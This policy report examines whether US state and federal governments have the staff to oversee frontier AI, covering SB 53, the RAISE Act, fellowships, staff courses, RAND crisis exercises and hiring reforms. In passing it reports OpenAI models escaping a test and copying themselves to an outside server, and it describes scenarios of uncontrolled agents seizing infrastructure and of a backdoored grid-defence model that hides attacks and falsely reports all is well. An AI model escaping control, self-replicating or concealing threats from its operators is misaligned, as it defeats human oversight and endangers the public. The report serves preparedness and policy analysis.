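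From 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and governor a yearly report on the incidents, with the companies' identities removed. According to the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the report must not include anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law covers so few companies that Cal OES may have to leave out most of what happened to avoid identifying them. The public may never learn from these reports whether OpenAI reported the July break-in.

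The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), from a March hearing, lists the governor's budget requests for fiscal year 2026–27. The table shows the two requests for SB 53 alongside some others on the agenda.

| Office | Task | Posts | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Receive SB 53 incident reports and risk summaries | 2 | $618,000 |
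| Department of Justice | Implement and enforce SB 53 | 8 | $2.2 million |
| Department of Justice | Enforce the state's AI Transparency Act | 4 | $1.2 million |
| Cal OES | Write a guide to cooperation on AI cybersecurity | 2 | $717,000 |
| Cal OES | Help local governments plan for pets in evacuations | 3 | $668,000 |

The committee's staff recommended leaving all five items open for a later decision, so the final sums may differ. The requests still show how much work the governor's office expected SB 53 to involve. The two requests for SB 53 total ten posts and about $2.8 million. Cal OES, which would have 1,914 posts in all, requested more posts for its pet team than for frontier AI, though the pet team would have to help cities and counties across the state while the AI team would deal with a handful of companies.

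#### How the cost of the reporting office went missing

California's legislature checks the cost of bills before it passes them, but its check of SB 53 left out the costs of Cal OES, the office that receives companies' reports under the law. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analysed the bill in August, when it would have had companies report to the attorney general. The attorney general's Department of Justice estimated that it needed eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not do the work without new money. Late amendments then moved the reports to Cal OES. According to the Senate budget staff's agenda, the administration said these amendments were the reason the analysis did not include Cal OES's costs.

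The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on amendments published late the week before. Legislators therefore seem to have cast their final votes without an official estimate of the cost of receiving and reading the reports.

The Justice Department's request stayed at eight posts even though the department no longer had to receive and review reports. Perhaps the first estimate was too low, or investigations and lawsuits had always accounted for most of the work. The original eight were to be attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries in the department's consumer protection section, with money for outside consultants. The list does not mention anyone who evaluates AI models.

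Some of SB 53's terms are hard to apply without experts. The definition of catastrophic risk in AGORA's copy of the law excludes information that is already public "in a substantially similar form". A developer could argue that its model's advice on growing a pathogen does not count, because textbooks contain the same advice. To test that argument, Cal OES would need a biologist who knows which steps the textbooks omit.

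The new posts were also due to start late, because their funding would begin with California's fiscal year on 1 July. That was six months after the law took effect and about three weeks before OpenAI published its account of the break-in. Cal OES does not seem to have announced who it has hired for them.

#### The bill to build expertise

A second bill in the same session, SB 69, would have addressed the shortage of knowledge by requiring the Justice Department to set up an AI team, recruit or train legal and technical specialists, and report on its work every year. The department estimated that it would need 28 posts and $7 million a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025). Two Assembly policy committees approved the bill by 14 to 0 and 12 to 0, but the appropriations committee held it back on 29 August 2025, according to CalMatters'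 *SB 69* page, and it went no further that year.

The most likely reason is money. Three months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *California’s AI bills run up against cash-strapped state budget* (2025) had predicted that the August hearings would cut the cost of AI bills. Legislators found it easier to impose duties on companies than to pay the people who would enforce them, though nobody voted against the idea that the state needed AI experts.

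California has since added to the work. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to speed up a system of independent safety audits and to explore further requirements for the most advanced developers. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes this as reviving parts of a bill he vetoed two years earlier. In November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The ten posts in the March agenda predate both the order and the announcement.

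#### What two people can do in a year

A rough calculation shows how far Cal OES's two posts would stretch. It assumes that:

- the law's reporting duties fall on either 6 or 12 developers, since California publishes no list;
- each post provides 1,800 working hours a year, or 3,600 together;
- each developer sends four risk summaries a year, and each takes 40 hours to read, check and query;
- the portal and the yearly report take 600 hours.

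Whatever remains is available for incidents. A simple incident might take 80 hours and a harder one 200.

| Developers | Hours on risk summaries | Hours left for incidents | Simple incidents per year | Harder incidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 960 | 2,040 | 25 | 10 |
| 12 | 1,920 | 1,080 | 13 | 5 |

On these assumptions, the team has a third of a post for each of six developers, or about one and two-thirds if the Justice Department's eight are included. That could be enough in a quiet year, but reports from the public would take some of the same hours, and a case like the OpenAI break-in could occupy both people for months. Developers must also send urgent reports within 24 hours, and two people working 40 hours a week without ever overlapping would cover less than half of the week's 168 hours. An emergency agency can find someone else to answer the phone overnight, but that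 person would have to recognise that a model copying itself to an outside server is urgent enough to wake a colleague.

### New York: an office that charges the companies

New York gave the job to its Department of Financial Services, which otherwise mainly supervises banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. It gives a new office in the department, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), the power to write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

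Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that develop frontier models must register with DIGIT by 1 January 2027, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, developers must submit summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)). DIGIT must publish a yearly report on frontier model safety and recommend changes to the Act.

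Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee on 21 September, six months after she signed the final text and just over three months before the law takes effect. Marc Gilman, the deputy director, is a technology lawyer who formerly ran compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The registration portal opened on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead enforcement of the Act, headed by Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the economic justice division of James's office.

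Both of these leaders come from law or compliance, which suits the work of writing rules and bringing cases, but it is unclear who will judge whether a company's safety tests are meaningful. James's unit is supposed to give technical help to investigations across her office, but StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) also lists privacy, scams, chatbots, children's safety and intimate images among the unit's subjects. How much time that will leave for catastrophic risk is unknown.

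The state's main answer is a new research centre at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York, with $55 million in donations and capital funding. It will evaluate advanced models independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. PYMNTS's *New York Launches AI Safety Center Ahead of RAISE Act Deadline* (2026) adds that it will draw on experts from institutions around the state. University researchers could give DIGIT the technical judgement it lacks without leaving their academic careers. However, capital funding usually pays for buildings and equipment, not salaries. The Act mainly requires companies to register, publish and report, so the centre may depend on their goodwill to test unreleased models, as CAISI does.

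DIGIT does not seem to have published its budget or number of posts, so nobody can repeat the Californian calculation for New York. In September it had one announced full-time employee for perhaps six developers, though the wider department presumably lent some of its own staff. Its funding is more promising than California's because large developers will share the department's costs through a "pro rata assessment", according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. If DIGIT hired ten people at $275,000 each, the amount California's Justice Department requested per post, six companies splitting the bill equally would each pay about $458,000. That is less than 0.1% of the revenue that brings a company under the law. With a fee like this, DIGIT could avoid the kind of budget dispute in which SB 69 failed.

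New York and California are probably better prepared than most states. According to StateScoop, a November report by the national association of state chief information officers found that at least 46 states had put someone in charge of AI. But 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget, and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge. These officials mainly oversee their own governments' use of AI, so the figures are weak evidence of whether states have staff who could assess an AI developer.

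### Where states get their expertise

States employ so few specialists that they rely on outside experts. The most influential example is the 2025 *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Newsom announced the expert working group that wrote it on the day he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and SB 53 later adopted recommendations from the report. The group could review the evidence more thoroughly than a committee aide handling dozens of other bills, and it gave legislators who disagreed about SB 1047 something to agree on.

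But a state that commissions an expert report still needs someone to read next year's incident reports. SB 1047 would have created a state board to regulate frontier models, but Newsom vetoed the bill and California got a study instead. (He said he objected because the bill regulated models by size and not by use, so he may not have opposed the board.) In its analysis of SB 69, the appropriations committee also noted that most of the working group's recommendations do not address the government's own need for expertise. The group finished in June 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's models broke out of their test.

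Legislative task forces and temporary commissions have a similar weakness. They suit part-time legislatures because they can take evidence between sessions, when members have more time, but their knowledge tends to be lost when they disband. For example, under the August 2025 version of SB 53, a consortium would deliver a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, by January 2027 and then dissolve. The agency in charge estimated the cost at $2.5 million, nearly as much as the yearly request for all ten SB 53 posts, and expected to use contract workers because the deadline was so short. Those workers would probably be gone before anyone built the cluster.

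States can also share what they learn. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing this through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The platform would be particularly useful for companies' reports on internal models. Narayan notes that most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model, which no state employee could have tried out. An analyst in Albany who noticed a gap in a company's risk summary could alert a colleague in Sacramento. A state without specialists would gain less, since nobody there could interpret the documents. The email experiment with state legislators found that expert information raises interest in AI policy, but a state with interested legislators would still need analysts to interpret the reports.

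Unlike the other sources, attorneys general have the power to investigate and sue. They also have experienced litigators and can hear from insiders. In September, James's office publicised a portal for technology workers who want to report dangerous AI development. Whistleblowers can explain what internal documents mean, which partly makes up for a shortage of technical staff.

But attorneys general usually act after something has gone wrong, and most learn about AI from others. North Carolina's Jeff Jackson and Utah's Derek Brown chair a bipartisan AI task force of attorneys general, which will bring experts together, develop basic safeguards and provide a standing forum. Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force* notes that the announcements included statements from the task force's partners, OpenAI and Microsoft. A state may one day have to sue OpenAI for misleading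 it, so it should have another source of advice.

### Would one federal regulator do it better?

These shortages give supporters of preemption a serious argument. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and every state that regulates frontier developers will read reports from the same companies. If every state created ten posts, the number California's governor requested for his state, they would need 500 people, about as many as the federal Tech Force had hired by mid-November for every kind of technical work. That would be about 83 officials for each of the six developers, many of them checking the same risk summary. At $2.8 million a state, the posts would cost about $141 million a year. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would give CAISI $100 million.

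Separate state laws also create work for companies. A company may have to report the same incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. Engine complains that a startup with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. That objection applies more to the many laws on chatbots and other products than to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, whose heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

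The federal government does not yet do this job, which weakens the pooling argument. CAISI is small, has no permanent director and may not publish its assessments, and no federal statute requires developers to send it incident reports. If Congress displaced the state laws without creating a federal equivalent, California's two report readers would lose their work and no federal official would take it over. The states have also hired few of the scarce specialists so far. California's original list of posts and New York's announced appointments are mostly for lawyers, analysts and administrators, whom a federal testing laboratory would not be short of. The Binghamton centre is the most likely to compete for model evaluators.

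Several regulators can also be worth the duplication. If the White House suppressed a federal finding, state officials might still have the developer's own report. But that is a reason to have two or three capable offices, since 50 weak ones would not provide the same protection.

Under a compromise already in their laws, regulators in New York and California can accept reports made under a federal rule in place of the state's own, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. In New York, the developer must still send the state a copy. A well-staffed federal office could therefore do most of the technical work, and the states would keep the power to act if that office stopped doing it. Neither state can use this option for most incidents until a suitable federal rule exists.

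The state laws remain in force for now. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a national framework and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the order does not itself preempt state law and that any challenge would need further action by an agency or a court. StateScoop overstates the order's legal effect by describing it as banning states from enforcing their AI laws. Two attempts to pass preemption through Congress had failed by April 2026, according to the Institute for Family Studies (2026). In November the Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft, and none of the three leading frontier bills would override stronger state laws.

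The White House still wants to limit state AI laws. An official told Newsday in September that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". The uncertainty alone may weaken the state offices, because an engineer with other offers has little reason to join an agency whose work Congress might end within a year or two.

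## Fellowships, training and exercises for officials

Government offices that cannot hire an AI specialist can sometimes get one through a fellowship. Several American nonprofits recruit people who know the technology, pay them, and place them in congressional offices or agencies for a year or two. Other programmes train existing staff or run afternoon-long crisis simulations for officials. Together, these programmes have reached several hundred people. Their organisers mostly count participants and track the jobs they take later, which doesn't measure whether anyone made better decisions.

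### How a placement works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places specialists in AI and biotechnology, trains its fellows remotely and part-time so they can keep their jobs during training. Fellows in the 2027 class learn how the federal government works and how to write policy memos from January to March, then find a host congressional office, federal agency or think tank and start work by the summer (Opportunity Desk, 2026). Applications for the previous class closed on 28 August 2025 (Horizon Institute for Public Service, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*), so an applicant on a similar timetable could wait nine months or more to start. An office that suddenly needs help with a bill therefore cannot count on getting a fellow in time.

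The placement lasts one or two years, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service pays the fellow from $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, depending on experience. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies. The host therefore gets a full-time specialist without spending its own budget, and its staff decide what the fellow works on. According to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*, Horizon has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was adding 35 in 2026, its largest class so far.

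TechCongress, another nonprofit, places people only in Congress. Applicants write essays and a policy memo and go through several rounds of interviews, according to Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. Those chosen attend a three-week orientation, then interview with congressional offices. Early-career fellows stay for ten months and mid-career fellows for twelve (Siegel Family Endowment, 2023). TechCongress had hoped to place 20 fellows in 2026 but placed 15, which brought its total since 2015 to nearly 140.

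TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* describes what each of the 15 fellows works on. Nine of the descriptions mention AI, often alongside subjects such as energy, intellectual property or the future of work, and none mentions catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan released the draft Great American AI Act with Rep. Jay Obernolte in June, but the fellow in her office works on privacy. A fellow who handles "AI governance" may well spend time on catastrophic risk, but most of these placements add general technical knowledge.

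The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, trains people who already work in government. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes FAI's two programmes. The Conservative AI Policy Fellowship teaches mid-career staff from Congress and the administration. The AI Policy Leadership Network, which FAI co-sponsors, offers more senior policymakers dinners, sessions with experts and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Samuel Hammond, who directs FAI's AI policy work, told Transformer that technical talent is especially scarce on the right. He also said that congressional staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction.

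In November, Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* described preparing policymakers for superintelligence as the team's daily work. Hammond adopted the administration's new vocabulary but asked the administration not to call every old algorithm "super intelligence". FAI does not seem to have published how many officials it has trained.

Fellows at the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, stay outside government and write proposals for it. More than 3,700 people applied to its 2026 programme, according to its *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. One proposal from the 2026 fellows would bring outside testers into the scheme that the June 2026 executive order created. The Defense Department would assign the testing to federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which would cost roughly $30–75 million in the first year.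 The NSA's director would still make the final decision.

With 3,700 applicants, even a class of 37 would have had a hundred for every place. Many people evidently want to work on AI policy, which makes it harder to blame the government's shortage of experts on a lack of interest. But applying for a fellowship is much easier than accepting a federal job with capped pay and a long security check, and nobody knows how many of the applicants could test a frontier model.

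### What fellows do and where they go next

Shorr's *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018) seems to be the only independent evaluation of any of these fellowships. It draws on a policy consultant's interviews with ten TechCongress fellows and seven of their supervisors. Seven fellows had worked on letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six had helped with hearings and five had joined meetings with visitors to the office, but only two had worked on bills. Fellows and supervisors both valued the meetings, because a fellow could tell when a lobbyist's claim about the technology was wrong.

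Some fellows were useful almost immediately. In the first month, one noticed that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required, a gap that an office without technical staff could easily miss. Another admitted that he at first created more work than he saved, because colleagues had to correct what he wrote. A third, who had more policy experience than most, thought that a background in activism had helped more than one in engineering, because advocates learn to break a problem into pieces that Congress can deal with.

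The evaluation deliberately includes very little about weaknesses. Shorr wrote that the project did not focus on judging performance, and he put questions about how TechCongress could improve into a separate confidential report. He developed the evaluation with TechCongress's founder, and the Ford Foundation paid for it, according to FedScoop's *Tech fellows provide value for members of Congress*. It predates ChatGPT by four years. It is decent evidence that technologists can be useful in Congress within weeks, but nobody compared their offices with similar offices that had no fellow.

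TechCongress publishes more about its fellows' careers. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of the program's 130 fellows, or 27%, had become full-time congressional staff by December 2025. Five were from that year's class, including one who now advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI and export controls and another who became a technical adviser to the Senate Homeland Security Committee. On a jobs site, TechCongress reports that more than two-thirds of fellows stay in the public sector. Both figures can be right if many fellows go on to federal agencies or other public bodies.

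Figures for Horizon vary more. According to its job advertisement, "a large majority" of alumni stay in policy and public service. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, puts the share at 100%, and Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* puts it at 90% or more. These figures may come from different years. None of them shows how many alumni stay in government, because "policy" includes think tanks, where Horizon places some fellows.

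One would also expect high retention from people who gave up other work to try a career in policy, and some of them would probably have found government jobs anyway. TechCongress or Horizon could estimate how much difference its fellowship makes by tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected. If half of those applicants also entered government within two years, the fellowship would account for far fewer careers than its retention rate suggests.

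### Who pays the fellows

Horizon began with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy (2022) recommended $2,869,940 for the first class, including money for the organisations that hosted fellows. Politico examined the arrangement in October 2023 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Three senators leading work on AI legislation for then majority leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing system for AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

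The AI researcher Deborah Raji told Politico that the network would steer Congress away from present harms such as bias and misinformation, and towards licensing rules that protect the leading companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the conflict of interest, arguing that fellows should not draft laws or educate lawmakers on subjects in which their funders have a stake. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

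Horizon co-founder Remco Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said its grant to OpenAI was not an investment and that licensing would burden the richest developers most. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. However, Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold a particular worldview.

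The criticism returned in 2025, this time over chip exports. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that some Horizon fellows had worked on limiting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that many people in the effective altruism movement support. Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill giving American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and it said that the hosts alone decided what the fellows worked on.

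The two controversies make a plain commercial motive less likely. Licensing might help OpenAI and Anthropic, but limits on chip exports reduce Nvidia's sales. A shared concern about catastrophic risk would explain support for both policies better than shareholdings would. Such a shared concern is still a form of influence, and an office whose only AI specialist came through Horizon might hear too little from sceptics. But neither article shows that a fellow changed a legislator's position. The senators who asked for fellows may already have been worried about AI. Someone close to Horizon also told the Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism.

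Stretton's rule would keep fellows away from the subjects where offices most need their help. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, proposed a milder remedy to Politico, full disclosure of where fellows come from. If a memo on licensing listed its author's funder, a legislator could seek a second opinion.

TechCongress limits the risk differently, by taking no corporate money, getting no more than 20% of its budget from any one funder, and giving funders no say in choosing or placing fellows. Horizon does not accept government or corporate money either, according to fundsforNGOs, but the foundations behind it have overlapping donors. Good Ventures, which Moskovitz and Tuna also run, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The fellowship programmes are also linked by funding, since Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*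 lists grants from Horizon of $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists and $240,000 to TechCongress.

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks these fellowships are broadly positive, especially when they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he asked Transformer why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Horizon and TechCongress took about 50 fellows between them in 2026. Hiring 50 specialists at $113,000 each, the stipend that Longterm Wiki gives for Horizon, would cost Congress less than $6 million a year before benefits and overheads. Kosar says few members want to argue for more staff because voters often assume that Congress already has too many.

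Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress after working for a House member, agrees that the expertise "needs to live in-house", Roll Call reports. He planned for good fellows to convince offices to create permanent posts, and the 35 fellows who became congressional staff suggest that this sometimes works. But Senators Ron Wyden and Brian Schatz, whose offices had each hired a former fellow by 2018, both took new TechCongress fellows in 2026. They may want more technologists, but it is also easier for an office to accept a free fellow than to fund another salary.

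### Courses for staff

Short courses take much less time. The best-known is Stanford University's annual boot camp for congressional aides, which ran for three days in August 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 24 staffers and 15 numbered sessions lasting 15½ hours in total. No session was devoted to catastrophic risk, though four came reasonably close to the subject, and no session description mentions the break-in.

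| Session | Length | Main subjects in its description |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and robust AI | 1 hour | Driverless vehicles, autonomous aircraft, acceptable risk |
| Governance | 1 hour | Regulations, guidelines, public bodies that evaluate AI |
| National security | 1½ hours | Espionage, intelligence, strategic competition |
| AI agents | 1 hour | Jobs, security flaws, handing control to agents |

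If all four had dealt only with catastrophic risk, they would have filled 29% of the session time, and the real share was probably much smaller. Health care, education, robotics and energy each had an hour too, which is reasonable for aides who deal with all these subjects. The staffers could also have asked about catastrophic risk in the governance session, where the speakers included Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the California report behind SB 53, and Rob Reich, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. Raji, the critic of Horizon, was on the same panel.

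Most speakers were academics. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, spoke at one of the dinners, and a panel on business included people from Google DeepMind and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Nobody on the agenda worked for an organisation such as CAISI or METR that tests frontier models before release.

The boot camp attracted some of the right people, including aides to three members of Congress who have put forward proposals on advanced AI: Lieu, Obernolte and Hawley. Hawley's aide listed AI alignment and control among his main interests. But fewer than half of the 24 biographies mention AI, and the group represented fewer than one in twenty congressional offices. Attendance has hardly grown since the first camp in 2022. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* reports 24 aides that year, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024. Stanford does not seem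 to have published any test of what attendees learned.

The *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* at Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy teaches congressional staff how to write laws that agencies can carry out. Its spring 2026 course ran on Friday evenings from 20 March to 1 May, a total of 17½ hours if the class met every week. Its designer, Emily Tavoulareas, helped found the US Digital Service, according to the school. The course covers technology and legislation in general, but an aide who had taken it might think to ask, before a bill on AI incident reporting passes, who will read the reports. Georgetown could test whether the course works by comparing bills its students draft with similar bills by other aides.

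Agency staff have fewer options of this kind. FAI's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship admits people from the administration, though it is unclear how many are career employees and how many political appointees. Horizon also places fellows inside agencies. One, a data scientist, went to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and studied whether export controls could reduce the combined risks of AI and biotechnology. The government then offered him a job. In June 2026 the same bureau restricted Anthropic's models. An analyst who understands both the technology and the bureau's powers could matter a great deal in such a case, but nobody has reported whether he was still there or was consulted.

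Stanford ran a California State Boot Camp on AI for state officials in 2024, and Longterm Wiki reports that Horizon is expanding to state-level fellowships in Texas. State programmes could make an unusually large difference because state legislatures have far fewer staff than Congress. But these programmes are much less developed than the federal ones, and neither Stanford nor Horizon seems to have published results for them.

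### Simulated crises

Fellowships and courses teach officials about AI, and simulations let them practise making decisions under pressure. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, runs the largest series of these simulations. Each exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen people play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser.

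Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. It has two turns:

1. A massive cyberattack hits the United States, and the government cannot work out who is behind it. The players read intelligence reports, question an expert, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a response to the president.
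2. About a week later in the story, investigators trace the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through networks around the world, nobody knows what they want, and they have taken over some robots, drones and control systems for water and power. The players must now decide what to aim for and what to recommend.

The players recommended very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that by the second turn the agents had spread so far that an effective response might be almost impossible. The players concluded that before such a crisis the government would need the ability to analyse unfamiliar AI models quickly, backup systems for communications and critical infrastructure, and a plan for finding infected machines and shutting them down. They did not think the United States had prepared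 such a plan.

RAND's choice of scenario partly determined these results, since players who don't know who attacked them in the first turn will want better ways to find out. Their comments on where the knowledge would come from are more revealing. Several noted that most AI talent works in the private sector, so the government might need AI companies' help to analyse the agents, and that it would also need information from the owners of the affected networks. As in the electricity alarm case, officials might have to rely on the developer whose model had caused the trouble.

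The break-in at Hugging Face, nine months after RAND published the report, was far smaller but posed a similar puzzle, since even OpenAI was apparently slow to realise that its own models were responsible. Playing Robot Insurgency might have helped an official think of a runaway model sooner, but no one seems to have checked whether any players were involved in the response.

In another RAND scenario, a virus that AI helped to design is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of the exercise with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. The players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They also had to judge whether AI had transformed the threat or merely made an old one worse, and whether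 to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Legislators face the same choice when they weigh licensing against more money for biosecurity.

By October 2025 RAND had run 52 exercises across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, who works on the series. At two hours each, that is about 700 places, or 13 to 14 per exercise. The number of officials is lower, because researchers and company executives also played and some people may have taken part more than once. The total has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. Donors to this work include Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, which also funded Horizon. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

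In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the think tank CIGI hosted a day-long scenario exercise for people from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios but describes its findings as preliminary. The people who would have to write the missing plans are more likely to attend an exercise when a central government office hosts it.

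RAND's researchers designed the exercises mainly to gather ideas, so their reports record what the players wanted but not whether they got better at handling a crisis. Because RAND runs the same scenario repeatedly with different groups, it could also measure learning. It could brief a random half of the groups on AI beforehand, then ask outside experts to grade every group's recommendations without knowing which groups had been briefed. To test whether the benefits of practice last, it could bring some players back a year later for an unfamiliar scenario and compare them with newcomers who have similar jobs.

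## Proposals to change hiring, budgets and institutions

Fellowships bring specialists into government without changing how it hires or spends money. Other proposals would change hiring and budget rules, or the institutions themselves. Agency heads could adopt some of these immediately. The largest require legislation, and Congress does not seem to have passed any of them by early December 2026.

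### Faster hiring and higher pay

The easiest reform is wider use of direct-hire authority, which needs no new law because the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) can grant it wherever it finds a shortage of candidates. In December 2023, OPM granted the authority across the government for several kinds of AI job. Brookings found that agencies still advertised most AI jobs under the usual procedure, though some of the advertisements it studied predate OPM's decision.

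Direct hire removes only part of the delay. Even expedited routes routinely take three to six months, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The report adds that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to assess specialists quickly, which limits the benefit of skipping the formal ranking of applicants. Direct hire also sets aside the preference for veterans, so using it widely could meet political resistance.

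Higher pay limits need an act of Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Reps. Obernolte and Trahan, would let the commerce secretary hire CAISI's scientists and engineers outside the normal rules and pay them up to the vice president's official salary. That salary is a little under $300,000, well above the cap on most white-collar federal pay. The draft would also remove the legal limit of 15 similar expert appointments at NIST. Raising the pay of 50 senior evaluators from $195,000 to $290,000 would cost about $4.8 million a year before benefits.

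That would cost little, but it would not match the shares a frontier developer offers. It would mainly attract people who already want the work and cannot quite afford the pay cut. One precedent suggests that the authority alone does little. Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security special powers over pay for cybersecurity staff in 2014, but the department did not open the resulting hiring system until 2021.

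Agencies can also borrow employees from universities and national laboratories, and share the cost with them, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which many fellowships use. The law excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggests that Congress extend the law to these companies, with safeguards against undue influence.

Those safeguards would be hard to write. An OpenAI engineer on loan to CAISI could not credibly judge OpenAI's models, and if assigned only to other companies' models, the engineer would spend the year with access to competitors' secrets. Borrowing more people from universities and laboratories avoids most of this problem and is already legal.

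### A crisis on the power grid

*Building AI Surge Capacity* is mainly about emergencies in which the government would need outside experts for a few weeks. It describes seven possible crises. In one, according to LawAI's copy, several regional grid operators have jointly deployed a frontier model to defend the power system against cyberattacks. Operators notice small, unexplained fluctuations in power flow that become more frequent, but the model keeps reporting that all is well. It has also stopped flagging one kind of probe it used to catch. A week earlier, a foreign adversary with a history of developing cyberweapons invaded an American ally.

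The operators suspect that the adversary has planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model ignore certain attacks, but they cannot find any malware. Leaving the model running may help the attackers, but switching it off at once may disrupt the grid. The government would need people who can search the model for a backdoor, build ways to detect similar ones elsewhere and design a safe way for humans to take over.

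The table shows when such people could start if the operators called for help on 1 March and the government began every process that day.

| Step | Typical time | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Experts needed | Days or weeks | March |
| Expedited hiring | 3 to 6 months | June to September |
| Secret clearance | Several months | Summer |
| Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence | 6 months to more than a year | September to the following March, or later |

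A specialist who needed the highest clearance would arrive in September at the earliest, about six months after the call. If the clearance process began only after hiring, the earliest arrival would be in December.

Many specialists could not join the government at all. The best person for a job might work at an AI company, own stock in it and not be an American citizen. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act does not cover the company. The government could appoint the specialist as an expert or consultant, but people appointed this way cannot do work that regular employees do. A Schedule A appointment allows a wider range of work, but the salary cost cannot be shared. The stock could create a conflict of interest under any of these routes, and only citizens can get the necessary clearance.

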